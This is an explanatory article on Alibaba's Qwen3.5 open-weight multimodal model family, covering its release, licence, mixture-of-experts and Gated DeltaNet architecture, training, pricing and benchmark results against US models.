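# Qwen3.5: Alibaba's open-weight multimodal models of early 2026

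## What Alibaba released, and under what terms

Qwen3.5 is a family of AI models from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. Between 16 February and 2 March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released eight of them for anyone to download, and the company's cloud division sold access to two hosted versions with extra features. All of the models take text, images and video as input and produce text. Alibaba aimed them at developers building software that carries out tasks on its own, and advertised their low running cost as much as their ability.

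A model of this kind processes text as tokens, each typically a word or part of a word, and converts images and video frames into tokens too. It computes a probability for each possible next token based on the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine this computation. Training sets them and they stay fixed afterwards, so anyone who has the weights file has, for most practical purposes, the model. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including the user's input and the model's own output.

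An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run it, even offline, and train it further on their own data. A hosted model runs only on the developer's servers, and customers pay by the token. Either kind can serve as an agent, which carries out a task over many steps by using tools or operating software. For example, an agent might search the web, then open a spreadsheet and fill in what it found.

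In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each layer has many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. The model needs memory for all its parameters but computes with only a fraction of them, the active parameters, for each token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Alibaba includes the total and active parameter counts in the names of its MoE models, so "397B-A17B" means 397 billion parameters in total and 17 billion active.

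### From Qwen3 to Qwen3.5

Alibaba released the previous generation, Qwen3, in April 2025. Its six dense models and two MoE models handled only text, and the largest of these had 235 billion parameters. The team built a separate line, Qwen3-VL, for images and video and released it in September. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, the largest model of that generation, which has more than a trillion parameters.

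The design of Qwen3.5 comes from Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, a side project the team released on 11 September 2025. Qwen describes it in its official code repository as an "ultra-sparse" model built for extreme efficiency. It activates 3 of its 80 billion parameters for each token, just under 4%, compared with about 9% for the largest Qwen3 model. It also replaced most of the standard attention layers with a kind that needs less computation. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, the technical post that accompanied the first release, the new family uses the Qwen3-Next architecture, and its largest model activates a little over 4% of its parameters for each token.

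Alibaba calls the Qwen3.5 models "natively multimodal" because it trained each one on text and visual data together from an early stage. It therefore dropped the separate vision-language (VL) line. The models support 201 languages and dialects, up from 119.

### The eight downloads

The open-weight models came out in three batches, the largest first.

| Model | Released (2026) | Total parameters | Active parameters | Type |
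|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 16 February | 397 billion | 17 billion | MoE |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 24 February | 122 billion | 10 billion | MoE |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 24 February | 35 billion | 3 billion | MoE |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 24 February | 27 billion | all | dense |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 March | 9 billion | all | dense |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2 March | 4 billion | all | dense |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 March | 2 billion | all | dense |
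| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2 March | 0.8 billion | all | dense |

Only three of the eight are MoE models, but Alibaba's publicity for the family leads with the MoE design, and some coverage attributed it to every size. The subheading of *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes "MoE performers" starting below a billion parameters, although the article's text correctly distinguishes the MoE models from the others. Qwen's technical description of the 27B model lists an ordinary feed-forward network where the 397B model has 512 experts.

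The 27B model therefore computes with more parameters per token than the 397B model does. The larger model is hard to run because of the memory it needs. Willison (2026), in his blog post *Qwen3.5*, put the download at 807 gigabytes, or about two bytes per parameter, and noted that a third party, Unsloth, already offered compressed versions from 94 to 462 gigabytes. Qwen's example commands for the full model spread it over eight graphics processors, while the equivalent commands for the 4B model use one.

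Qwen lists the same context window for all three of these models, 262,144 tokens, or very roughly 200,000 English words. Users can extend it to about a million tokens with a technique called YaRN, which rescales the way the model encodes each token's position. Common open-source tools apply the same rescaling to inputs of every length. Qwen warns that this may hurt performance on short texts, so it recommends turning YaRN on only for long ones.

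The main downloads are models already trained to follow instructions and to reason before answering. For some sizes Alibaba also published the base model, the version before this training, which researchers often prefer as a starting point for their own. VentureBeat's *Alibaba's new open source Qwen3.5 Medium models offer Sonnet 4.5 performance* reported that Alibaba released a base version of 35B-A3B, and *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) tested base versions of that model and of all four small ones.

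### Plus and Flash

Alibaba's documents describe Qwen3.5-Plus inconsistently. In the press release of 16 February, Alibaba (2026) said the 397B model was "also named 'Qwen3.5-Plus'". In the technical post, Alibaba Cloud called Plus the hosted model and listed features that the downloadable model lacks, including a default context window of one million tokens and built-in tools that Plus can choose among as a task requires. Willison found the naming "a little confusing" and quoted Junyang Lin, then the Qwen team's technical lead, who described Plus as a hosted version of the 397B model with a longer context window, web search and a code interpreter.

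Lin's account matches the technical post and the description that accompanies the weights, so it is more reliable than the press release, which looks like a simplification. Reporters repeated the simplification. Caixin Global's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.5-Plus, Undercutting Gemini 3 Pro on Cost* (2026), for example, reported that Alibaba had open-sourced Plus itself. The difference matters when reading test results, because a score for Plus may reflect tools and settings that someone running the downloaded model does not have. Plus and the downloadable model can also become less alike over time. Alibaba Cloud later offered a second snapshot of Plus, dated 20 April, which it described as substantially better at agentic coding, but Qwen's repository records no matching new 397B download.

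Qwen describes Qwen3.5-Flash as the hosted version of a smaller model, 35B-A3B, also with a million-token window and built-in tools. *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*, from the research group Epoch AI, classes it as a closed-weights model released on 25 February.

Both were cheap. The lowest international prices in Alibaba Cloud's *Model list*, as of 1 April 2026, were these:

| Hosted model | Context window (tokens) | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
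|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 262,144 | $1.20 | $6.00 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 1,000,000 | $0.40 | $2.40 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 1,000,000 | $0.10 | $0.40 |

(The same page still recommended Qwen3-Max as the "most capable" of the three, while calling the text performance of Plus comparable to it.)

Customers in China paid much less, 0.8 yuan (about $0.12) per million input tokens at launch. Alibaba said this was about one-eighteenth of Google's price for Gemini 3 Pro, Caixin Global reported. On Alibaba Cloud's price page for the model, *qwen3.5-plus*, the Singapore rate for international customers is 3.67 times the Beijing rate, or roughly one-fifth of Google's price. The 0.8 yuan rate applies only to requests with up to 128,000 input tokens. Above 256,000, the Beijing rate is 4 yuan, so a customer who fills most of the million-token window pays five times as much per token.

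### The licence, and what stayed private

Qwen (2026) wrote in the repository in March, "All our open-weight models are licensed under Apache 2.0." This standard, relatively permissive software licence lets anyone use the files for any purpose, including commercial use, modify them, and redistribute the result, even as part of a closed product. People who redistribute the files must include the licence text, keep the existing copyright notices and mark what they changed. The licence sets no fee or revenue threshold. It is also irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its terms, so when Alibaba put a later model under stricter terms in August 2026, the change did not affect the rights of people who already had Qwen3.5.

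Apache 2.0 does not require developers to disclose how they made a model, and Alibaba disclosed little about how it made Qwen3.5. It did not release the training data or the training code. Alibaba had given a total of 36 trillion training tokens for Qwen3, but for Qwen3.5 it reported "trillions" of multimodal tokens, significantly more visual-text data than before, and stricter filtering. It did not list the data sources or their proportions. The DeepLearning.AI article lists the vision encoder (the component that turns images into tokens), the training data and the training methods as undisclosed.

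Alibaba's press release called all this "open-source", a term many people in the field reserve for models that come with much more. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. It classed 27 releases as merely open-weight and 14 as ones outsiders could in principle reproduce. None of the 27 provided training code or enough information to replicate the data. They met at most 10 criteria, while every release in the reproducible group met at least 14. Earlier Qwen releases met between 3 and 5. The study normally included a model only if its developer had published a technical report, so its figures are a better guide to the class Qwen3.5 belongs to than to Qwen3.5 itself. Alibaba's secrecy was ordinary by that standard, but it prevents outsiders from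 searching the training data for public benchmark questions, so they cannot rule out that a high score partly reflects memorization.

In its February post, Alibaba Cloud promised a technical report with further results on how performance grew with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The report might have filled some of the gaps, but it does not seem to have appeared. In August 2026 the repository's suggested citation for Qwen3.5 was still the February blog post. Two papers from November 2026, *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) and *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), cite that post for Qwen3.5, although both cite a technical report for Qwen3. The only report with Qwen3.5 in its name, *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026), covers a separate hosted model that also handles sound. Alibaba's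 public record of the eight open models therefore consists of a blog post, a press release, the descriptions that accompany the downloads and the files themselves.

### What the release was for

Alibaba gave two purposes for the models. The first was to act as agents on ordinary devices, and its press release described a "visual agent" that works with smartphones and computers by interpreting what is on the screen. Alibaba also promised to make such agents affordable, arguing that for most teams, cost did more than capability to keep multimodal AI at the demonstration stage. This argument has some merit, because an agent may take dozens of steps over one task, and at each step the model has to process a growing record of screenshots, tool results and its own earlier reasoning. A price per token that seems trivial for a chatbot therefore adds up quickly.

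The best-known figure for the saving is Alibaba's claim that Qwen3.5 was 60% cheaper to use than its "immediate predecessor". RTHK's *Alibaba looks to beat benchmarks with Qwen push* (2026), a Reuters story that the Hong Kong broadcaster carried on launch day, reports this claim and the company's statement that the model was eight times better at processing large workloads. The story does not name the predecessor, and the 60% figure is not in the text of the press release or the technical post.

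The "eight times" figure probably refers to a comparison with Qwen3-Max, although The Decoder's *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5 signals that China's open-weight AI race is far from slowing down* treats Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest open Qwen3 model, as the direct predecessor. In its technical post, Alibaba Cloud reported that the 397B model generates text 8.6 times as fast as Qwen3-Max with a context of 32,000 tokens, and 19 times as fast with 256,000. The corresponding figures against Qwen3-235B-A22B are 3.5 and 7.2. "Eight times" looks like 8.6 rounded down, and Alibaba's press release mentions a "significant reduction in deployment expenses" in the same sentence as a comparison with Qwen3-Max.

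It is harder to tell what the 60% measures. It could be price, since output from Plus costs exactly 60% less than output from Qwen3-Max on the international list. But input costs 67% less, and on the mainland Chinese list the two discounts are about 52% and 68%, so the match may be a coincidence. It could also be memory. BestHub's *Alibaba’s Qwen 3.5‑Plus*, an article on a developer site, gives the 60% as the reduction in graphics-processor memory needed to run the model, compared with Qwen3-Max, and Qwen3.5's 397 billion parameters are about 60% fewer than Qwen3-Max's trillion. On either reading, the claim compares Qwen3.5 with a much larger model that Alibaba never released for download. Someone already running the 235B model on their own machines should not expect to save 60% by switching, and would need more memory.

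## How the models work

The computation a language model needs for each token grows mainly with the number of parameters it uses and the length of the text so far. The larger Qwen3.5 models use MoE blocks so that each token needs fewer parameters. Full attention compares each token with every earlier one. To reduce this work on long texts, the whole family replaces most of its full attention with a method that keeps a memory of fixed size.

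### One token's path through the 397B model

The model's vocabulary has about 250,000 tokens, up from about 150,000 in Qwen3. According to Alibaba Cloud, this makes encoding and decoding 10–60% more efficient in most languages, presumably because the same text takes fewer tokens. The model stores a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, for each token in the vocabulary, and this vector passes through 60 layers. In each layer, a token mixer brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MoE block then processes the token on its own. Both add their results to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

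Qwen describes the 60 layers as 15 identical groups of four. Three layers in each group mix tokens with Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, and the other uses full attention. The Korean-language blog DimensionSTP reviewed the published code and settings and found the same three-to-one pattern in the 27B, 35B and 122B models.

In the code, the MoE block's router scores all 512 experts for each token and picks the ten with the highest scores. It rescales those ten scores to add up to one, and the block combines the experts' outputs in these proportions. A shared expert also processes every token, with a gate that sets how much it contributes. The largest open Qwen3 model had 128 experts, used eight per token and had no shared expert.

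Each expert has three weight matrices. Two of them each reduce the 4,096 numbers to 1,024, the expert multiplies the two results together (after applying a simple function to one of them), and the third matrix expands the product back to 4,096. Qwen's published dimensions therefore give these counts:

- One expert: 3 × 4,096 × 1,024 ≈ 12.6 million parameters
- All 512 routed experts in 60 layers: about 386 billion
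- The ten chosen experts and the shared one, in 60 layers: about 8.3 billion

About 97% of the model's parameters are in the routed experts, and each token uses about 2% of those. Each token also uses all of the roughly 9 billion other parameters, which are in the token mixers and the vocabulary tables. The totals, about 17 billion active parameters and 397 billion overall, match the model's name. Anyone can check the model's dimensions in its files.

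### Gated DeltaNet

Both kinds of token mixer compute three vectors from each token: a key, which acts as a label; a value, which is the content stored under that label; and a query, which is matched against keys to retrieve content. Full attention keeps every earlier key and value in the KV cache and compares each new query with all the keys. Linear attention instead keeps a single matrix, S. In its simplest form, it adds the product of each new value and key to S. Multiplying S by a query then returns the values whose keys resemble that query.

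The trouble with plain addition is that nothing ever leaves the memory. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, proposed this update instead:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

- $S_t$ is the memory after token $t$, and $S_{t-1}$ is the memory before it.
- $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the token's key (scaled to length one) and value.
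- $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory survives.
- $\beta_t$, also between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the new value replaces the old one.
- $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged.

To read the memory, the model multiplies $S_t$ by the query $q_t$. In the 397B model, each memory is a 128 × 128 matrix, and every Gated DeltaNet layer has 64 of them. The model computes new values of α and β from each token.

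Suppose the memory holds 5 under key A and 3 under key B, and the two keys are at right angles, so they do not interfere. A new token arrives with key A and value 2. If α and β are both 1, the bracketed term erases the 5 and leaves the 3 alone, and the last term writes the 2, so key A now returns 2. Plain linear attention would add the new value to the old one, so key A would return 7.

Mamba2, an earlier design, has the decay α but no targeted erasing. It could make key A return 2 only by setting α to 0, which would also erase the 3 under key B. Decay is still useful when the text changes subject and most of the memory is out of date, so Gated DeltaNet has both mechanisms. In this rule, β controls both erasing and writing. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) later gave them separate controls.

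### Why some full attention remains

A 128 × 128 memory can store values under at most 128 keys that are all at right angles to one another. With more keys than that, some overlap, and reading one value also brings back parts of others, which Yang and colleagues call "memory collisions". These collisions matter most when a model has to retrieve something exactly, such as a serial number from a contract.

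Their experiments show the problem in small models of 1.3 billion parameters. A model with only Gated DeltaNet mixers found a number hidden in an essay 92% of the time at about 4,000 tokens, but only 30% at 8,000. They had trained it on texts of 4,000 tokens, so the longer length was also unfamiliar. On six retrieval tasks with real documents, it averaged 30.6%, against 37.0% for a standard full-attention transformer. Two hybrids averaged 39.0% and 40.1%. Their attention layers covered only the most recent 2,000 tokens, but the documents were no longer than that, so the layers worked like full attention in this test. Raschka (2026) likewise writes in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, a survey of new model designs, that Qwen keeps full attention in one layer in four because Gated DeltaNet retrieves less precisely.

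Alibaba did not publish a comparison of this kind when it released Qwen3.5. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qiu, Wang, Li et al., 2026), a paper on a later Qwen model, reported one in August 2026. It compared three versions of a 25-billion-parameter model based on the Qwen3.5 architecture, all trained on the same amount of text. The version with Gated DeltaNet in three layers out of four averaged 53.8% on nine benchmarks, against 49.9% for the version with full attention in every layer, and scored higher on eight of the nine. So the hybrid did not sacrifice quality for speed, at least at that size. However, the benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code, and none tests retrieval from long documents.

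Marie (2026), in *Qwen3.5: Scaling Hybrid Attention to 397B Parameters*, took the release of Qwen3.5 as proof that Gated DeltaNet scales. Marie had considered the question open because Qwen3-Next did worse than the much smaller Qwen3-32B, although Alibaba had trained Qwen3-Next on 15 trillion tokens and Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion. Qwen3.5 shows that a hybrid can work at 397 billion parameters, but Alibaba also changed the data and the later training, so the 25-billion-parameter experiment is better evidence of what the attention design contributes.

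Each of Qwen3.5's remaining full-attention layers has a gate that can reduce its output. Attention weights must add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. In that case much of the weight goes to the first token of the text, a pattern called an attention sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Qwen team and university researchers, compared more than 30 remedies. The best was the gate Qwen3.5 uses, which multiplies the attention output by numbers between 0 and 1, so that the layer can contribute almost nothing when no earlier token is useful. It cut the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, nearly eliminated sudden jumps in the training loss, and added less than 2% to the running time.

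### Memory and speed

In the full-attention layers, 32 query heads share two key-value heads, each with 256 dimensions. (A head is one of several attention computations that a layer runs in parallel.) At two bytes per number, each token adds this much to the KV cache:

15 layers × 2 heads × 256 dimensions × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 30,720 bytes, or about 31 KB

The attention cache for a full context of 262,144 tokens takes about 8 GB, compared with 32 GB if all 60 layers used full attention. The Gated DeltaNet memories add about 94 MB at the same precision, however long the text is. The caches they replace would take up that much space at about 1,000 tokens, so the design saves no memory on texts shorter than that.

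The 24 GB saving applies to each conversation, because each needs its own cache, while all the users of a server share one copy of the weights, an 807 GB download. Thirty conversations at full length would need about 240 GB of cache instead of about 970 GB.

A smaller cache also makes generation faster, because the hardware has to read the cache again for every new token. The effect should grow with the length of the text, and Alibaba Cloud's reported speeds fit this. The 397B model's throughput advantage over Qwen3-Max more than doubles between 32,000 and 256,000 tokens. Qwen3-Max is a much larger model, though, so the comparison reflects both the difference in size and the new attention design.

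The comparison with Qwen3-235B-A22B is more informative, because that model uses only about 30% more active parameters than the new one. The new model's throughput advantage over it also doubles, reaching about seven times on very long texts. This is plausible because the older model has 94 full-attention layers, each with four key-value heads of 128 dimensions, so its cache takes about 193 KB per token, six times as much as the new model's.

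Throughput counts the tokens generated for all users together, not the speed each user sees. Han and colleagues report that with audio input, the text-generating part of Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the hosted model that also handles sound, produced 57 tokens per second for one user and a total of 266 for eight, or about 33 each. Alibaba Cloud did not state the hardware or the number of simultaneous users behind its ratios for the 397B model. Anyone with a large enough server can repeat the comparison with the 235B model, but not the one with Qwen3-Max, whose weights are unreleased.

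Yang and colleagues measured the speed of the underlying method outside Alibaba, but only in training and only for their 1.3-billion-parameter models. On texts of 2,000 tokens, the ordinary transformer was the fastest because its software is highly optimized. This fits the calculation above, which showed that the design helps much more with long inputs, such as an agent's growing record of its work, than with short questions.

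### Images and "early fusion"

Alibaba credits Qwen3.5's visual ability to "early fusion" of text and images. Raschka, discussing another Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, points out that researchers use this phrase in two senses. It can refer to the training schedule, with images included from the start of pretraining or soon after, or to the design, with the model taking in image and text tokens in one sequence.

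Alibaba's documents use "early fusion" to describe training. Qwen writes of "early fusion training on multimodal tokens", and Alibaba Cloud lists early text-vision fusion under pretraining. Neither document states when images were added to the training or in what proportion, and this can't be determined from the finished weights.

Han and colleagues call Qwen3.5-Omni "natively" trained on text, images and sound, yet they built it by connecting a sound encoder to a Qwen3.5 language model that Alibaba had already trained. So the word "native" doesn't establish the timing either. For Qwen3.5 itself, "early" is more specific, but the only evidence for it is Alibaba's statement.

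The model also fits the design meaning, which outsiders can check. Qwen classifies it as a language model with a vision encoder. The encoder's output joins the text in the input sequence, and the language model processes them together. The previous vision line, Qwen3-VL, also fed image features directly into some later layers. DimensionSTP found that the settings for this mechanism are empty in the 35B and 122B models, and saw no clear sign of it in the public code.

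Qwen3.5 has a separate vision encoder, even though it uses early fusion. Early fusion refers to when images enter the training and does not determine which components a model has. *Qwen3.5: Nobody Agrees on Attention Anymore* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, wrongly concluded from early fusion that the model needs no separate vision adapter.

The February release did not identify Qwen3.5's vision encoder. In the Qwen3.5-Omni report, Han and colleagues use the same encoder and list it as SigLIP2, a type that Google developed by training it to match images with captions. They add that Alibaba trained the encoder on both images and video. The report also gives a total of about 4 trillion tokens for one training stage, nearly half of them audio, but this covers the extra training that produced Omni, not Qwen3.5's own training.

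### How Alibaba trained the models

Alibaba Cloud describes three techniques in some detail. One is arithmetic in FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits instead of the usual 16. Most of the heavy computation used FP8, while software checked for problems and kept sensitive layers at 16 bits. Alibaba Cloud reports that this halved the memory for intermediate results and sped up training by more than 10%. It also says the method remained stable over "tens of trillions of tokens", the closest it comes to giving the size of the training run. These claims cannot be verified from the finished weights alone.

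Multi-token prediction is easier to verify, because the download includes the module that performs it. During training, the model learns to predict several future tokens as well as the next one. When the model generates text, this small module drafts a few tokens ahead, and the main model checks them all in one pass. Each accepted token saves a pass through the 60 layers. Qwen's example commands set the module to draft two or three tokens at a time. The benefit depends on how often the main model accepts the drafts, and Alibaba gave no figure for Qwen3.5. In tests of the later Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which drafted four tokens at a time, the average accepted length was about 4.1 tokens.

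The third technique, reinforcement learning (RL), matters most for the models' abilities. The model practises in environments, such as a set of software tools with a goal to reach. Alibaba Cloud wrote that the gains over Qwen3 in post-training, the stage after pretraining, came mainly from scaling up "virtually all RL tasks and environments we could conceive". Its evidence is a chart showing the model's average rank on five agent benchmarks improving as the number of environments grows. A rank depends on the other models compared, so it does not measure how much better the model became.

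The scale is also unclear. Qwen refers to "million-agent environments", while Alibaba Cloud describes a training system that can accommodate "million-scale agent scaffolds and environments". The second phrase seems to describe the system's capacity rather than the number of different tasks the model practised. The system runs the attempts and the learning separately, so that neither has to wait for the other. Alibaba Cloud says that this and other changes made training three to five times as fast, but it does not list the environments, the rewards or the computing power used for them. The Hugging Face article called the details "sparse".

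Outsiders can test part of the claim on the 35B model, because Alibaba released versions from before and after post-training. Comparing them would show how much post-training added in total, but would not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other methods, such as learning to imitate good answers. Han and colleagues describe combining the two for Omni. They trained specialist models for areas such as coding and vision, then used the specialists' outputs to teach a single model. Alibaba may have made Qwen3.5 in a similar way, but it has not said so.

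### What the next design kept

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model described in the August 2026 design paper, has 125 billion parameters and activates 6 billion of them. The paper shows which parts of Qwen3.5 its developers still thought were worth keeping.

| Component | Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|
| Layer pattern | three Gated DeltaNet, one full attention | same pattern, but sparse attention replaces full attention late in pretraining |
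| Position encoding in attention layers | rotary (RoPE) | rotary (RoPE) |
| Gate on Gated DeltaNet output | unbounded (SiLU) | between 0 and 1 (sigmoid) |
| Vectors carried between layers | one | four, with gates |
| Lookup tables for short token sequences | none | 51 billion extra parameters |
| Main training algorithm | AdamW | Muon |

The team kept the position encoding because, after post-training, models without it were much more likely to go on generating text without stopping. In pretraining, those models had done about as well as models with it.

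The most important change is in the attention layers. For each token, the new model first selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens that look relevant, plus the last few, and attends only to those instead of to all the earlier ones. With a million tokens of context, this made the attention computation 4.9 times as fast during generation. Full attention in a quarter of the layers had evidently still required significant computation at that length.

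Qwen3.5 may not be able to make reliable use of the million-token windows that Alibaba advertised. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* also reports a test of a version of the new model that kept full attention, and so had the same layer pattern as Qwen3.5. The task was to find the right one of eight similar items in a long text. The model scored 94% at 256,000 tokens, 31% at 512,000 and 21% at a million. Qwen3.5 itself may do better or worse.

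The paper's main claim is that the new model, before post-training, roughly matches a 397B-A17B predecessor while using about a ninth of its training computation. That predecessor may not be Qwen3.5, because the results table labels it Qwen3.7-Plus and its scores differ from those Alibaba Cloud published for Qwen3.5 in February. For example, it scores 70.9 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with the published 76.0 for Qwen3.5.

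## How Qwen3.5 compared with US models in tests

In Alibaba's own tests, the 397B model often beat the leading US models on image tasks but usually trailed at least one of them on text tasks. It was also somewhat behind the US leaders in independent tests. In one of these, it nearly always guessed when it lacked the correct answer.

### Alibaba's comparison

Alibaba Cloud compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Its February post has 40 language tests, a category that includes mathematics, coding and agent work. Qwen3.5 beat all three US models on five of them:

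- IFBench and MultiChallenge, which test how well a model follows instructions
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions, when the models could use tools
- BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web
- NOVA-63, a multilingual test

Qwen3.5 trailed all three of its US rivals, Gemini, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, on 11 of the 40 tests, including LiveCodeBench (programming problems), Terminal-Bench 2 and HLE without tools. On another 24 it scored between them. It beat Gemini on 17 tests, GPT-5.2 on 15 and Opus 4.5 on 13.

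Qwen3.5 did better on the 44 vision tests. On 20 of them, it beat every US model that had a score, though Gemini's was the only US score on three of those. It tied with Gemini for first place on one test, trailed all three US models on another (MMVU, a video test) and placed between them on 18. The remaining four tests have no US scores. *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks* reported that the model beat all three US models on 28 of the 44, but Alibaba Cloud's table does not support that figure. Even adding the tie and the four tests without US scores gives only 25.

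Gemini was the strongest US rival on vision. Qwen3.5 beat Opus 4.5 on 34 of the 37 vision tests they share, GPT-5.2 on 26 of 35, and Gemini on 23 of 39.

These five rows are fairly typical (all scores are percentages):

| Test | Task | Qwen3.5-397B | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real software bugs | 76.4 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 76.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | working in a command line | 52.5 | 54.0 | 59.3 | 54.2 |
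| IFBench | following precise instructions | 76.5 | 75.4 | 58.0 | 70.4 |
| MathVision | mathematics with diagrams | 88.6 | 83.0 | 74.3 | 86.6 |
| OSWorld-Verified | operating a desktop computer | 62.2 | 38.2 | 66.3 | no score |

The last row matters because Alibaba promoted the model as a "visual agent" for phones and computers. Alibaba Cloud listed three tests of this ability. Opus 4.5 scored higher than Qwen3.5 on OSWorld-Verified, and Gemini scored higher on ScreenSpot Pro. The third test, AndroidWorld, has no scores for US models.

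### Test conditions

The size of Qwen3.5's lead over US models on BrowseComp depended on how it managed its context. In this test, an agent reads so many web pages that they eventually fill its context window. Qwen3.5 scored 69.0 when Alibaba Cloud removed earlier tool results once they passed a set length, and 78.6 with a "discard-all" strategy. The best US score was 67.8, from Opus 4.5, so Qwen3.5 led by either about one point or about eleven. Alibaba Cloud did not state how the US models managed their context. The fairest comparison is with the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, which scored 74.9 using discard-all.

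Qwen3.5's win over Gemini on BabyVision, a test of basic visual skills, depends on the code interpreter. Qwen3.5 scored 52.3 when it could run code and 43.3 when it could not, while Gemini scored 49.7. Without that win, its total would fall from 20 wins to 19. On V*, a test of finding small details in images, Qwen3.5 also did better with code but led either way.

Alibaba Cloud's method on MathVision favoured the other models. It tested Qwen3.5 with one fixed prompt, but ran the others with two prompt formats and reported the higher score.

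The choice of US models for comparison also became outdated quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month as Qwen3.5, and a February round of coding tests already included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

### Independent results

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B*, gave the model 45 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score, the day after the launch. Qwen3.5 ranked third among open-weight models, behind two much larger Chinese models, GLM-5 (50) and Kimi K2.5 (47). Qwen3-235B, from the previous generation, had scored 29.

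Measurements made outside Alibaba show that Qwen3.5 improved on Qwen3, with much of the improvement in agent work. On GDPval-AA, which compares models' output on office tasks such as preparing presentations, Qwen3.5 had an Elo rating of 1,221, which was 361 points higher than Qwen3-235B. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of that size means winning about 89% of direct comparisons. Qwen3.5 also scored 27 percentage points higher on a hard version of Terminal-Bench and 28 points higher on IFBench.

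Artificial Analysis compared Qwen3.5 mainly with other open-weight models. One of the better sources for a direct comparison with US models is *SWE-rebench*, a coding benchmark that the cloud company Nebius regularly updates with tasks from active open-source projects. Nebius runs every model in the same software framework and tracks which tasks are older than each model and so might have been in its training data. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench: February Results* describes a round with 57 new tasks. Qwen3.5 solved 59.9%, compared with 65.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 64.4% for GPT-5.2 at medium effort.

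The gap between Qwen3.5 and Opus 4.6 is equivalent to about three tasks, so the exact ranking means little. SWE-rebench's notes also describe the top models as "separated by small gaps". With five attempts per task, Qwen3.5 solved 71.9% at least once, slightly more than Opus 4.6, which suggests it could solve about as many of the problems but less consistently. Despite its low price per token, Qwen3.5 cost $1.18 per problem, against $0.62 for GPT-5.2, according to AI Productivity, a site that reported the results.

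Qwen3.5 did beat the US models of its time in a narrower field, scanning probe microscopy, a group of techniques for imaging surfaces at very small scales. On *SPM-Bench* (2026), which tests knowledge and reasoning about these techniques, the hosted Qwen3.5-Plus scored 0.881, compared with 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.863 for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then passed it with 0.908.

The US government has tested other Chinese models in more depth, including GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) concluded in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that its overall capabilities were similar to GPT-5.2's. If so, no earlier open-weight model was clearly better than GPT-5.2. Qwen3.5 was only third among open-weight models in February, so it was probably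 somewhat worse than GPT-5.2. This evidence is indirect because CAISI's results tables do not include Qwen3.5.

### Guessing

Artificial Analysis also runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions that models can decline to answer. Among the questions a model does not answer correctly, the hallucination rate is the share on which it guessed instead of declining. Qwen3.5's rate was 88%, barely lower than Qwen3-235B's 90%.

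Out of every 100 questions, Qwen3.5 answered about 30 correctly and about 62 incorrectly, and declined about 8. Subtracting the wrong answers from the right ones gives its Omniscience Index score of −32. Kimi K2.5 scored −11 and GLM-5 scored −1. Qwen3.5 scored 16 points higher than Qwen3-235B, almost entirely because it answered more questions correctly (30% instead of 22%).

The HLE results were similar. In Alibaba's comparison, Qwen3.5 scored below all three US models without tools and above all three with tools. It therefore makes sense to connect the model to a search engine for factual questions, especially since it rarely declines to answer when it is unsure.

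### Why its index score fell

Artificial Analysis later changed the tests in its index, and the same model scored lower with unchanged weights. Its score fell from 45 in February to 34 on version 4.1.1 of the index and 18 on version 4.3.2.

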